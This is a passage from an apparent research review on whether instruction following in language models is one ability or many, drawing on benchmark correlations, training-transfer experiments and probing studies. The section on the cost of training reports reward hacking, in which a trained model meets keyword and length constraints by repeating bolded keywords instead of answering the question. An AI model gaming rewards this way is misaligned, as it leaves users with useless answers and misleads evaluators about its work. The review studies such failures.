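| ComplexBench and InfoBench | 0.89 | 0.58 |
| FollowBench and InfoBench | 0.88 | 0.60 |

Every correlation is lower for the changes, but all are still positive. Differences in size or pretraining between the starting models can't explain these remaining correlations. This modestly supports the idea that the benchmarks measure something in common. That could be general capability, though, since some of the changes, such as training on mathematics problems, could help with many tasks.

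IFEval agrees least with the other benchmarks in both columns. For instance, a version of Qwen2.5-1.5B trained to imitate example responses scored 66% on IFEval, and a version trained by reinforcement learning (in which a model earns rewards for responses that meet the constraints) scored 45%. But the version trained by reinforcement learning scored higher on all six other benchmarks, including by 6 points on ComplexBench and 16 on FB-Bench.

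IFEval and broader tests also disagreed in earlier work. In *Chasing Random*, Diddee and Ippolito (2024) trained many versions of an early model, LLaMA-7B, on different selections of example requests and answers, then compared the versions' accuracy on IFEval with their win rates on AlpacaEval. The two results were only weakly related with 1,000 training examples, and the relation was close to negative with 10,000.

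All these models had the same starting point, and in the runs with 1,000 examples their MMLU scores were between 34.3% and 35.4%. General capability was therefore nearly constant, much as if we had controlled for it with a partial correlation. If one distinct ability determined both IFEval and AlpacaEval results, we would expect the two benchmarks to still agree somewhat.

That argument holds only if the versions differed by more than chance, and they may not have. Diddee and Ippolito used only 300 AlpacaEval prompts to save money, so each win rate has a standard error of up to about 3 percentage points. Most of the selection methods also didn't consistently beat choosing examples at random, so the versions may have been too similar for any two tests to rank them reliably. The result is a reason to doubt that AlpacaEval and IFEval are interchangeable for measuring small differences between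 weak models, but it doesn't show how they compare across today's models.

### Ceilings and small gaps

Some disagreements between rankings are about models that are practically tied. In the scores that Qian and colleagues list, IFEval and IFBench disagree about only four of the 55 pairs of models. Two of those disagreements involve the best three models:

| Model | IFEval (%) | IFBench (%) |
|---|---|---|
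| Llama 3.1 70B | 87.2 | 32.2 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 86.6 | 32.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 86.6 | 32.4 |

Llama is first on IFEval and last of the three on IFBench, but none of the gaps is as large as one percentage point. The standard errors are larger than that, at about 1.4 points for a score of 87% on IFEval's 541 prompts and about 2.7 points for a score of 32% on IFBench's 300. If Llama had scored one point more on IFBench, the tau between the two benchmarks would have been 0.92 instead of 0.84. A rank correlation is sensitive to chance differences this small because it gives a gap of half a point the same weight as a gap of 40 points.

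Sampling error limits how high a correlation can get. The relation is

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability₁ × reliability₂),

where a test's reliability is the share of the variation in its scores that is not error. Among the eight models that lead on IFMTBench, the number of prompts implies a reliability of about 0.90 for IFEval and 0.94 for IFBench. Two tests of exactly the same ability would then correlate at about 0.92. Sampling error of this kind is therefore a small problem when the models differ by several points, and a large one when they are nearly tied.

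Near-ties are more common when models score close to a test's maximum, as they did on some of the tests that Krakauer analysed. Gemini 3.1 Pro and gemma4 31B were 3 points apart on IFEval (96% and 93%) but 22 points apart on IFBench (71% and 49%). If most leading models score above 90% on IFEval, their order on it depends increasingly on luck and a few ambiguous prompts. A low correlation with a harder test would then mainly reflect how easy IFEval is for these models.

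Ceiling effects and range restriction both affect comparisons between leading models, the comparisons that matter most to people choosing a model. Researchers need more and harder tests to study these models.

### What a program counts as following

Every benchmark score depends on a grader, and each kind of grader makes particular mistakes. Grading programs are consistent, but they check only the rules their designers wrote. *Evaluating Ill-Defined Tasks in Large Language Models* (Zhou and Shbita, 2026) tested a "model" that gives the same output, such as "AAA", whatever the request. It scored 17.55 on IFEval, while GPT-2, a very early language model, scored 19.72.

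The fixed output passes because some constraints forbid things or set upper limits. A response of "AAA", for example, contains no commas and has fewer than 487 words. Zhou and Shbita note that the output did well mainly on constraints of form, such as length and letter frequency, rather than on constraints that depend on content.

If every model received the same free 17 points, neither the order of the models nor the correlations between benchmarks would change. The free points are a problem at the bottom of the scale, where two points separate a language model from a fixed string. Correlations that include very weak models depend partly on scores in this region. For models that score 80% or more, the free points matter little.

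Programs can also fail good responses. IFMTBench requires a translation to use the terms in a glossary, and its program checks for the exact word. In languages such as German, where nouns and verbs change their endings, a correct translation may need a different form of the word, so Sun and colleagues use a language model to recheck these failures. IFEval's loose scoring serves a similar purpose. Without such corrections, a model could rank lower because it used the correct form of a word.

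IFEval scores also depend on how the prompts are worded. Zhou and Shbita cite a study by Dong and colleagues in which scores fell by up to 61.8% when the researchers rephrased the prompts or reordered the instructions. If scores depend this much on phrasing, IFEval partly measures how familiar a model is with the benchmark's particular phrasing. Two benchmarks may then rank models alike only because their prompts are similar.

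### What model judges miss

Model judges grade less consistently than programs do. Zhou and Shbita found that ComplexBench scores for the same responses varied by up to 2% when the same judge graded them again. Scores also differed by 2 to 4% between the English and Chinese versions of the prompts. Variation of that size can change the order of models with similar scores, but not of models 20 points apart.

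*IF-RewardBench* (Wen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tested the judges themselves. Wen and colleagues collected 6,011 responses to 842 instructions, including long conversations and system prompts. When no program was available to check an instruction, trained annotators decided whether each response met each constraint. Judge models then made the same decisions, and Wen and colleagues compared the resulting rankings of responses. The table shows results for three of the judges and a separate group of human graders. The second column is an F1 score for violated constraints, which is high only if a judge finds most of the violations and raises few false alarms.

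| Judge | Agreement with the correct ranking (tau) | Finding violated constraints (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Human graders | 0.755 | 0.744 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.609 | 0.681 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.395 | 0.496 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 0.181 | 0.251 |

Judges mostly recognise when a response meets a constraint but often miss it when a response doesn't. The effect of this on benchmark scores is easy to work out. Suppose that a judge approves 95% of the constraints that a model met and, wrongly, half of those it violated. If m is the true share of constraints met, the measured share is

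0.95 × m + 0.50 × (1 − m) = 0.50 + 0.45 × m.

A model that truly meets 90% of its constraints scores 90.5%, and one that meets 70% scores 81.5%. The order is right, but the gap has shrunk from 20 points to 9, so sampling error can more easily reverse the order.

The judges made fewer errors on constraints about numbers and format than on those about style and situation, which depend more on interpretation. They also made more errors on responses from stronger models. Style scores are therefore probably less reliable than format scores, and this alone would lower the correlation between style scores and IFEval. If a style test had a reliability of 0.5 and a format test had one of 0.9, the two would correlate at only 0.67 even if they measured the same ability. A weak correlation between format and style scores is evidence of separate skills only if the style scores are known to be reliable.

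Errors can also make benchmarks agree too much. If a judge gives higher scores to long or confident answers, models that write that way will gain on every benchmark it grades.

This is a real possibility for the seven benchmarks in the Tencent results. The UTU Team used Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, the weakest judge in the table above, for all grading by a model. ComplexBench, FollowBench and InfoBench depend on it for some or all of their grades, and they agree with one another more than with IFEval, which uses only programs for grading. The closer agreement could mean that these three test a broader kind of instruction following, or it could come from the errors Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct tends to miss and the kinds of answers it tends to score higher.

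The poor result for this judge may overstate the problem. Wen and colleagues asked judges to rank several responses by the same model to the same instruction, and such responses often differ in only one or two of the constraints they satisfy. Differences between models are usually larger, and a judge's random mistakes tend to cancel out over hundreds of prompts, though its consistent preferences do not.

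Researchers could test the two explanations by having people, two unrelated judge models and, where possible, programs grade the same set of responses. If InfoBench and FollowBench still agreed more with each other than with IFEval when different judges graded them, the grader would not be the reason. If the extra agreement disappeared, the grading would have caused it.

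## Does training on one kind of instruction improve the others?

A training experiment compares a model with itself, before and after practice on one kind of instruction, so differences in size, data or developer cannot explain the result. The one-factor model makes a prediction about the changes in scores:

change in score = loading × change in ability + change specific to that test.

Suppose training on word limits raises a model's ability by half a standard deviation. Scores on a tone test with a loading of 0.8 should then rise by 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 standard deviations, without any training on tone. Gains from tricks that work only for word limits belong in the last term, which should be zero for the tone test. If word limits and tone are separate skills, the tone scores should barely change. If both scores reflect general capability, mathematics scores should rise too.

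Such an experiment can also distinguish the deep explanation of the general factor from the contingent one, because only the deep explanation predicts that training one skill will improve the others.

An improvement is more informative when the task is less like the training. A model trained to write 30 sentences may unsurprisingly get better at writing 10. We would learn more if it also got better at following unfamiliar constraints, following constraints that only a reader can judge, or working out what the user wants.

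### The same constraints with different numbers

Pyatkin and colleagues trained models by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. They added constraints to ordinary requests, had the model write 16 responses to each, and used programs to calculate the rewards.

One experiment changed only the numbers in the constraints between training and test. A limit on the number of sentences, for example, ranged from 20 to 40 in training and from 1 to 20 in the test. Models trained this way scored consistently lower on IFEval than models trained on the test range. Models trained on a wider range that included the test values did as well as those trained on the test range alone, and often better. So some of the gain did not carry over even to the same constraint with a different number. The models may have learned roughly how much to write as well as how to keep to the number given.

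### From familiar constraints to new ones

For IFBench, Pyatkin and colleagues collected constraints that users outside the team had tried with language models, and wrote others to cover basic skills. They kept the constraints that a short program could check and attached them to previously unpublished user requests. People then checked that each constraint made sense with its request.

Scores on IFBench were far lower than on IFEval. Tülu 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters, scored 82.4% on IFEval and 28.9% on IFBench. Pyatkin and colleagues attribute the gap to overfitting. This is plausible because developers often generate training examples to improve these scores. The report on the model Nemotron-4 340B describes generating such examples with IFEval's own constraint types.

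But the gap alone does not prove overfitting. Pyatkin and colleagues also chose difficult constraints for IFBench, and models would score lower on a harder test even if instruction following were a single ability. Their training results are better evidence. They trained models on 29 new constraint types, called IFTrain, and added between 5 and 25 of IFEval's types. IFEval scores were highest with all 25 types, while IFBench scores depended much less on how many they added, so practice on IFEval's constraints helped mainly with IFEval.

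Even so, training substantially improved performance on new constraints. A version of Tülu 3 rose from 81.1% to 92.2% on IFEval and from 25.5% to 44.6% on IFBench, although the training included none of IFBench's constraints. An instruction-tuned version of OLMo 2 rose from 61.7% to 74.5% on IFEval and from 16.7% to 44.6% on IFBench.

This is still transfer between similar tasks. Pyatkin and colleagues designed the training constraints to teach skills that models lacked, such as copying, counting and formatting, and IFBench tests those same skills. The Tülu model's score rose from 7% to 48% in IFBench's "words" category, but only from 45% to 53% in the "count" category. A model could make these gains by learning several separate skills, each useful for a few of the new constraints.

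Leaving a whole category out of training is a harder test. IFEval scores fell most when Pyatkin and colleagues left out length constraints or keywords, and barely changed when they left out constraints on upper and lower case or the "detectable format" category. The small changes may not reflect transfer from the remaining categories. The Tülu model already met 94% of the detectable-format constraints before this training, so it had little room to improve. It had more room on case, at 83%, but the published comparison uses the overall IFEval score, which could hide a drop in one category.

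Training with up to five or six constraints per prompt also gave better results than training with up to three, even though IFEval prompts have at most three and IFBench prompts at most two. The models may have learned to track several requirements at once, which would help with any kind of constraint. The gain could also come from more practice at each kind, since each prompt contained more constraints.

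Li and colleagues tested transfer between IFEval and IFBench in both directions. They trained two models on pairs of good and bad responses, using either IFEval's constraints or constraints from IFBench's training data. After training on IFEval's constraints, the share of IFBench prompts with every constraint met rose from 26.5% to 32.0% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 22.5% to 36.4% for Llama 3.1 8B. Training on the IFBench data raised IFEval scores from 71.2% to 82.2% for Qwen and from 80.6% to 88.7% for Llama. The first result is better evidence of transfer, because IFBench's training data, as Pyatkin and colleagues describe them, mix IFEval's constraints with new ones.

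### The cost to the rest of the answer

The trained Tülu model's score fell from 84.3% to 83.2% on school mathematics and from 68.7% to 66.4% on MMLU. Its gain in following constraints therefore did not come from a general improvement, which counts against the view that instruction-following scores mostly reflect general capability.

The model also became worse at answering ordinary requests. Its score on AlpacaEval 2 fell from 33.5 to 21.3. Pyatkin and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rate responses to IFEval and IFBench prompts as if the prompts contained no constraints, and it rated those written before the training higher. In one extreme case, a prompt asked how much a flower shop should cut its prices to maximise profit, and required certain keywords and at least 972 words. The response consisted of the keywords in bold, repeated many times.

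This is reward hacking, in which a model earns the reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. To reduce it, Pyatkin and colleagues added a second model that rated the whole response. A response that met a constraint gained an extra point if the rating was high and lost half a point if it was low. The AlpacaEval score recovered to 31.6, but the IFBench score was only 30%, so most of the original 19-point gain was lost. This run lasted 1,100 steps, about half the usual length, so more training might have closed some of the gap.

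Some of the earlier gain on new constraints may therefore have come from a change in priorities. A model that will give a worse recipe or calculation to satisfy a constraint does better on every test that scores only constraints. This is a kind of transfer, but most users would not call it better instruction following.

### From style and content to length and format

*VERIF* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2025) used a broader reward. Its 22,000 training instructions had an average of 6.2 constraints each, drawn from five types. Programs checked length, format and keywords, and a reasoning model, QwQ-32B, judged style and content. The reward was the average of the two results.

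They trained a version of Tülu 3 that had learned only from example responses. It improved on most of IFEval's constraint types, including some outside the five, though the gains were larger on types that the training covered. It did not improve on constraints about how a response starts or ends, or on constraints about language, where its accuracy was already 100%. The smaller gains on untrained types could mean that training raised a common ability as well as some specific skills, or that the untrained constraints share some steps with the trained ones, as in Thomson's explanation of correlated tests.

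Peng and colleagues then repeated the training with parts of the reward removed. The table shows the scores in per cent. Multi-IF tests constraints over multi-turn conversations in several languages, and CFBench covers a wide range of constraints, mostly in realistic requests.

| Reward in training | IFEval | Multi-IF, third turn | CFBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 68.4 | 40.3 | 63 |
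| Programs for length, format and keywords; model judge for style and content | 84.5 | 54.0 | 72 |
| Model judge for all five types | 81.7 | 51.2 | 70 |
| Model judge for style and content only | 76.2 | 52.0 | 73 |
| Programs for length, format and keywords only | 74.7 | 46.0 | 59 |

In the last two rows, a model rewarded only for style and content gained 7.8 points on IFEval, which tests constraints that a program can check. The model rewarded only for length, format and keywords gained 6.3 points. If format compliance were entirely separate from style and content, the first model should have gained almost nothing.

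Transfer in the other direction was much weaker. The model rewarded only by programs improved on IFEval and Multi-IF but lost four points on CFBench. That drop may be chance, since CFBench has about 1,000 prompts and the drop is less than twice its standard error, but the result still falls clearly short of the large gain that the other rewards produced.

The comparison puts the program-only reward at somewhat of a disadvantage, because about 78% of the constraints in the training data concerned style or content, so that reward did not cover most of each instruction. In the run that used only the judge for style and content, the prompts presumably still stated the length and format requirements, and the model may have learned to follow everything in them more carefully. Peng and colleagues conclude that removing either part of the reward makes the model worse, although the model trained without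 programs scored a point higher on CFBench than the one trained with the full reward.

Training with the full reward did not obviously harm other abilities. The model's AlpacaEval 2 score rose from 7.9 to 22.0, and its score on school mathematics rose from 78.8% to 83.4%. Pyatkin and colleagues' model instead fell from 33.5 to about 22 on AlpacaEval, but it had started higher because it had already had preference training. The two papers also report different AlpacaEval scores for the same untrained model, so comparing their results directly is risky.

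### When other people write and grade the test

A gain is less likely to come from the quirks of one scoring program if it also appears on a benchmark with a different kind of grader. Li and colleagues found some transfer to such a benchmark, FollowBench. Their training used only constraints that a program can check, but the share of FollowBench prompts with every constraint met rose by 4 to 7 percentage points.

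Goldstein and colleagues found almost no such improvement. They compared IFTrain with their own training set, LIFT-Train, in which the model drafts a document from an outline. In most of these tasks, each constraint applies to one section, such as a requirement that the history section be in German. A model judge also checks whether each section covers the required content. The table shows the change in Qwen2.5-7B's scores, in percentage points.

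| Benchmark | After IFTrain | After LIFT-Train |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval | +5.2 | +1.1 |
| IFBench | +16.0 | +0.8 |
| LIFT-Bench | +2.8 | +39.9 |
| AdvancedIF | −1.8 | +0.9 |
| ComplexBench | −0.8 | +0.3 |

Neither IFTrain nor LIFT-Train probably had much effect on AdvancedIF or ComplexBench. Goldstein and colleagues stress that IFTrain lowered scores on these two benchmarks while LIFT-Train raised them, but all four changes could be chance. AdvancedIF has 1,645 prompts, which gives a change in score a standard error of up to about 1.7 points. LIFT-Train raised scores by 40 points on its own benchmark but by only about one point on IFEval and IFBench.

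There was more transfer within LIFT-Bench. Goldstein and colleagues trained a larger model, Qwen3-32B, only on tasks with constraints for individual sections, and its score on tasks with constraints for the whole response rose from 0.604 to 0.805. Training on both kinds of task raised it to 0.896, so the sectional tasks alone produced about two thirds of that gain. Training only on whole-response tasks produced a little under half of the corresponding gain on sectional tasks. Both kinds of task used the same topics, constraint types and judge, so the training and test tasks were much more alike than when the test was AdvancedIF.

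*AdvancedIF* (2025) introduces a training method and the benchmark of the same name, which has human-written grading criteria for complex instructions and conversations. In the training method, one model writes criteria for each instruction, a second model is trained to check responses against them, and those checks serve as the reward. Mehta, Panavas and colleagues (2026) report in *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* that the method raised AdvancedIF scores by 6.7 points. They point out that the method trains for this kind of test, so the gain is little evidence about transfer to other kinds of instruction.

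Mehta and colleagues, who work at the data company Surge AI, trained the small model Qwen3-4B on about 900 prompts for tasks such as scheduling and business writing. Experts wrote 10 to 40 criteria for each prompt, and GPT-5-mini judged whether the responses met them. The share of criteria met on similar prompts kept out of training rose from 57.9% to 73.4%. Surge AI notes that such prompts share their authors, templates and judge with the training data, so testing on them can't show whether a gain is specific to any of the three.

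On AdvancedIF, the model improved by 8.4 points overall and by 6.0 points on single requests. This is the clearest gain on a separate benchmark graded by a model. Mehta and colleagues describe AdvancedIF as independently designed, with criteria written by different people. But Surge AI says it helped Meta build the benchmark, so the two may share ideas about what makes a good response. The result also comes from a single training run.

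### Earlier turns and unstated goals

The larger gains were on conversations and system prompts, although all the training prompts were single requests. On AdvancedIF, scores rose by 12.4 points for following a system prompt and by 7.1 for carrying context forward. One test of carrying context forward involves a karaoke playlist, and several turns earlier the user had ruled out songs unsuitable for families.

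Mehta and colleagues also tested the model on MultiChallenge, a public benchmark of conversations, where its overall score rose from 41.1% to 51.2%. The score for remembering earlier instructions rose from 23.6% to 45.7%, and the score for staying consistent with its own earlier answers rose from 33.5% to 44.0%. The score for "inference memory", using relevant facts from earlier in the conversation without a reminder, rose only from 59.5% to 65.3%. The different starting scores do not explain this order, because it is the same when the gains are measured in log-odds (1.00, 0.44 and 0.25).

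Mehta and colleagues suggest that keeping track of many requirements is the same skill whether they arrive in one prompt or over many turns. This fits the large gain in remembering instructions. It would also explain why using facts improved less, because a fact about the user is not a requirement to meet. They have not tested this explanation, and they tested transfer only on instruction benchmarks, so they cannot rule out that the model may have become more capable in general.

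Peng and colleagues saw similar gains. They trained on single requests in English, but performance on SysBench, a test of following system prompts, rose from 33.2% to 54.7%. The 14-point gain on the third turn of Multi-IF is weaker evidence of transfer, because later turns add more IFEval-style constraints, and a model that meets each constraint more often will also score higher there.

So some evidence suggests transfer to context use, mostly where the context consists of earlier instructions. None of these experiments separately tests transfer to goal inference, that is, whether practice with stated constraints makes a model better at working out what a user has left unsaid. Some of the criteria that Mehta and colleagues trained on do concern unstated wishes. Before writing the criteria, the experts put the user's intent into their own words. For example, someone who asks for help with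 their Spanish while fluently summarising a Spanish article on economics probably doesn't want beginner's vocabulary. But because the training included such cases, we can't tell whether practice with stated constraints alone would have helped.

AlpacaEval is the closest substitute because its judge compares whole answers and can favor a model that infers what the user needs. Training with only a program-checked reward lowered the Tülu model's AlpacaEval score.

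### Shared habits and narrow training

Even wide transfer does not establish a single ability. A model may just have picked up a habit that helps with every request, such as rereading the prompt or checking its draft against a list of requirements. Suppose that

chance of meeting a constraint = a × s,

where a is the chance that the model takes the constraint into account and s is the chance that it then succeeds. Say s is 0.6 for word limits and 0.9 for tone. If training raises a from 0.7 to 0.9, the pass rate rises from 42% to 54% for word limits and from 63% to 81% for tone. Both scores improve although the model is no better at counting words or matching a tone, and those two skills could be completely unrelated.

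One could call the habit of noticing requirements "the ability to follow instructions". The habit would be real and useful to measure, but much narrower than the name suggests, since it excludes meeting those requirements and guessing unstated ones. To help identify it, researchers could tell the untrained model to list every requirement and check its answer against the list. If that produced most of the gain that training did, the habit would be the better explanation.

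Some results hint that training can teach habits that help with other kinds of instruction. Peng and colleagues found that two models scored over 20% higher on IFEval when they had 64 attempts at each prompt and only the best counted. As on Inverse IFEval, the models could often produce the right response given repeated attempts, so training may mostly have made them more reliable. In Pyatkin and colleagues' experiments, a pretrained Llama 3.1 that learned to reason before answering scored 54.1% on IFBench, compared with 44.6% for the trained Tülu model, also based on Llama 3.1. The reasoning model did better on IFBench's new constraints despite scoring lower on IFEval (88.2% against 92.2%). Reasoning first may be a habit that carries over to unfamiliar constraints, but the two models also had different starting points.

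Failed transfer can also have more than one cause. In the equation for the change in score, the score on an untrained test stays flat if the test's loading is zero or if the training never raised the ability. The second explanation seems likely for IFTrain in Goldstein and colleagues' experiment. By step 180, the model was earning the maximum reward, and its typical response had shrunk from 114 words to about 29. By step 390, it was down to 18. Once a model can earn full marks with a string of required words, the reward does not favor learning anything broader, so the model's failure to improve on AdvancedIF is better evidence about the reward than about whether the skills are separate.

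The training method matters even when the amount of data is the same. Li and colleagues compared their method with rejection sampling, which pairs a response that passes with one that fails. With 12,000 training examples each, rejection sampling lowered Qwen2.5-7B's FollowBench score by about 5 points, while their method raised it by 5 to 7. Their method also includes slightly altered versions of each instruction, so a response can be right for one version and wrong for another. This makes it harder for the model to succeed without reading the exact constraint.

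Problems with the training don't explain every failure, however. Goldstein and colleagues did not see responses collapse in the same way under LIFT-Train, and the model improved greatly on documents with many constraints, yet its IFEval and IFBench scores hardly changed. Perhaps it mostly learned to write long, complete documents, which those tests rarely require. If not, this result is the hardest in these experiments to reconcile with one strong ability behind all the scores.

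Very broad training has the opposite problem, which is that several separate skills may each improve from their own examples. The prompts that Mehta and colleagues used, for instance, cover many tasks and both stated and unstated requirements. An experiment is most informative when it trains on one kind of instruction in many different settings and tests a very different kind. Training on style and content and testing on IFEval comes closest to this, and it did show transfer. Repeating that experiment several times, and also testing mathematics and unstated goals, would show how far the transfer extends.

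## Is there a shared mechanism inside the model?

Training a model on one kind of instruction sometimes helps it follow other kinds, but a training experiment can't show whether the same part of the model handles both. Researchers can look for such a part directly in models with public weights. As a model processes a prompt, each layer computes a list of numbers, often several thousand, for every token (a word or piece of a word). These numbers are called activations, and all of the model's output depends on them.

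A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's activations. To predict whether a model will follow an instruction, they record the activations at one layer for many prompts and note whether each response complied. They then look for weights that make

probe score = w₁ × activation₁ + w₂ × activation₂ + … + b

high for successes and low for failures. Together, the weights define a direction in the space of possible activations. If one direction separated success from failure for every kind of instruction, that would be evidence of a shared signal.

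A model may not use every signal that a probe can read, so researchers also try steering. They add a multiple of the direction to the activations while the model runs and check whether its behaviour changes.

### A direction that separates success from failure

*Do LLMs “Know” Internally When They Follow Instructions?* (Heo, Heinze-Deml et al., 2025) probed four models with up to 13 billion parameters on five of IFEval's instruction types, such as including certain keywords, avoiding others, or ending with an exact phrase. Each type was paired with the same 100 or so tasks, such as writing a résumé, so that the probe would learn about the instructions rather than the tasks. The main results use activations from just before the model starts to write.

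The probe's performance is measured by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success has a higher probe score than a randomly chosen failure, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. On tasks left out of the probe's training, AUROC was between 0.74 and 0.88. When Heo and colleagues left out a whole instruction type, it fell to between 0.50 and 0.56. They repeated the second test with 23 instruction types, in case four had been too few to learn from, and the averages were still close to 0.5. The direction therefore generalizes to new tasks but not to new instruction types, and Heo and colleagues conclude that a "global" instruction-following dimension may not exist.

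The probes may succeed even on new tasks just by detecting the instruction type and predicting success for the easy ones. Some of the five types are much easier than others. Phi-3 Mini always used a keyword the required number of times but produced the exact ending only 14% of the time. The table compares the probes with a predictor that uses only the instruction type. Its AUROC is calculated from the published success rates, assuming that the probes' results pool all five types.

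| Model | Probe on new tasks | Instruction type alone | Probe on new instruction types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.52 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.56 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.50 |
| Phi-3 Mini | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.55 |

The probes do slightly worse than the predictor that uses only the instruction type. They may have learned to recognize the type of instruction and little else that predicts whether the model will comply, which would also explain why they fail on new types.

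The steering test provides some evidence that the direction affects instruction following. When Heo and colleagues added it to the last layer's activations, success rates rose by 2 to 6 percentage points, while random directions lowered them. Mistral's rate rose from 58% to 64%. These gains are small, since each success rate was measured on about 500 prompts and has a standard error of about 2 points. Steering the opposite way reduced Mistral's rate to 54%, hardly lower than the 56% with random directions. Heo and colleagues trained the direction on all five instruction types, so the gains don't show that it would help with other types.

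### Steering one instruction at a time

In *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering*, Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2024) ran many requests with and without an instruction, such as "answer in lowercase", and averaged the difference in activations to get a steering vector for that instruction. They then removed format instructions from IFEval prompts and added the matching vectors to the models' activations instead. With neither the instructions nor the vectors, the models complied by accident about 10% of the time. Adding the vectors raised compliance to about 30%.

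Stolfo and colleagues computed a separate vector for nearly every instruction. The lowercase vector makes the model write in lowercase, but it doesn't make the model follow instructions better in general, as a shared mechanism would have to. Rocchetti and Ferrara, whose study comes next, nonetheless cite this work, along with that of Heo and colleagues, as evidence for a dedicated instruction-following dimension.

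The exceptions are within a single kind of instruction. A vector for "be brief" made Phi-3 more likely to keep to limits of one to five sentences. The vector could have this effect without encoding the limit itself, since shorter responses exceed a maximum less often.

Prohibitions behaved differently from other instructions. A vector computed from "do not use the word X" made the model more likely to write X, so Stolfo and colleagues had to subtract the vector for including the word. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) reports a related problem in ordinary prompts, where naming the forbidden word produces attention patterns that work against the instruction. A model could therefore fail at prohibitions for a reason unrelated to its ability to keep to a format.

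Some methods depend less on the particular instruction. *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection* (2026) describes one, SpotLight, that keeps a set share of the model's attention on the instruction's tokens, whatever the instruction is. This improves compliance, although such methods can make the text worse if they emphasize the instruction too much. If attention to the instruction is the shared mechanism, it resembles the habit of noticing requirements that could explain some of the transfer in training experiments.

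### When two instructions conflict

The best candidate for a shared direction comes from a study of conflicts between a developer's system prompt and a user's request. In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on pairs of incompatible constraints, such as answering in JSON or in plain prose. All the models met the constraints at least 94% of the time when there was no conflict, but they followed the system prompt between 10% and 96% of the time when there was one. The differences therefore came from which instruction the models prioritized, not from a lack of skill.

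When instructions conflicted, Llama 3.1 8B followed the system prompt least often. A probe on its activations predicted which instruction it would follow with 97% accuracy, compared with 80% for a classifier given only the constraints and how the prompt presented them. Balp-Straffon and colleagues then trained a probe for each of four conflicts and steered the model with the average of the four probe directions. This raised the share of coherent responses that followed the system prompt from 13% to 53%. At a slightly lower steering strength, the average direction raised the share to 40%, while no single direction raised it above 26%.

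The four directions may contain a weak common component that averaging strengthens, or the average may combine four separate corrections, one for each conflict. Even if the four directions were at right angles, their average, rescaled to the usual length, would still contain half of each. Averaging the directions from three conflicts and applying the result to the fourth would help distinguish these explanations.

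The direction that best separated the two outcomes raised compliance to only 16%, so a probe's accuracy is a poor guide to whether the model uses what the probe detects.

### Nine tasks and a general probe

Rocchetti and Ferrara (2026) designed the most direct test of a universal mechanism in *How LLMs Follow Instructions*. They probed three models, with 0.5, 2 and 8 billion parameters, on nine tasks: character count, word count, JSON format, including a word, excluding a word, topic, sentiment, toxicity and formality. For each task, they trained specialist probes to distinguish responses that met the instruction from those that didn't. They also trained a general probe on all nine tasks together. If compliance had a common signal across tasks, the general probe should do about as well as the specialists.

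| Average accuracy | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 0.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist for character count | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Specialist for topic | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| All nine specialists | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| General probe | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.63 |

The general probe is less accurate than most specialist probes in every model, but by only 4 to 8 points on average. This small gap is weak evidence of a shared mechanism, because a probe with thousands of weights can learn several unrelated signals at once and could match the specialists even if the tasks shared nothing.

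As a stricter test, Rocchetti and Ferrara applied each specialist probe to the other eight tasks. Some transferred well, such as Llama's topic probe, which was 78 to 87% accurate on the sentiment and word-exclusion tasks. Others worked only on their own task. If all the tasks shared one signal, nearly every probe should have transferred well, and almost none should have if the signals were unrelated. The mixed result suggests that groups of tasks have something in common, and that the groups differ from model to model.

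In the ablation test, they removed whatever one task's probe relied on and checked whether another task's probe still worked. To do this, they trained a probe, deleted its direction from the activations, trained another on what remained, and continued until accuracy fell below 55%. They measured the damage to the other task's probe as

normalised drop = (accuracy before − accuracy after) / (accuracy before − 0.5).

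A probe that falls from 90% to 70% has lost half its advantage over guessing, so its drop is 0.5. Most pairs of tasks showed little dependence, and any dependence often ran in only one direction. Removing the general probe's information barely affected most specialist probes. Rocchetti and Ferrara conclude that instruction following is the coordination of many language skills. This agrees with Purpura and colleagues' finding that compliance varies across constraints.

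However, the specialist probes could have stayed accurate even if the ablation removed a real shared signal. If the activations encode a response's length in many places, a word-count probe can work without a general signal of compliance, even if one exists. Rocchetti and Ferrara also changed only the information available to the probes and did not test whether the models' own responses got worse, so the experiment can't show which information the models use to follow instructions.

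### Reading a text or writing one

A more basic problem is that the models in this study were reading finished responses, not writing them, when the researchers probed them. Rocchetti and Ferrara collected a fixed set of texts, some written by four language models and some taken from existing collections, and ran each through the probed model after a prompt. To make a wrong response, they usually took a correct response to a different version of the task. For example, a good 20-word sentence became a failed response to a request for five words. The probes therefore test whether a model detects that a text matches a prompt. A model might detect that a sentence has the 20 words requested and still be unable to write one on request.

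This design also explains one of the main findings, that accuracy was near 50% before the response began and rose sharply afterwards. Before the response begins, the activations depend only on the prompt, which doesn't indicate whether a matching or a mismatched text will follow. Rocchetti and Ferrara interpret the finding as a sign that models monitor constraints while writing and don't plan for them, but even a model that plans everything in advance would give a result near 50% at that point. Heo and colleagues probed models before they wrote their own responses, so the two studies don't contradict each other.

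Some probes may also have picked up surface features of the texts. Accuracy on character count passed 90% within the first few layers, although the targets went up to 280 characters. A model seems unlikely to have counted the characters and compared them with the request that early. In Qwen, the signals that the probes used were often at least as strong in ordinary text with no instruction.

The averages in the table could hide a shared signal because they cover every layer and include the positions before the response, where no probe can beat guessing. If Llama's general probe scored 0.50 at those positions and 0.83 in the two later groups of positions, its average would be 0.72. But when Rocchetti and Ferrara looked at individual layers, the general probe never reached the specialist probes' best accuracy, so averaging doesn't fully explain the gap.

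### Shared reading and separate execution

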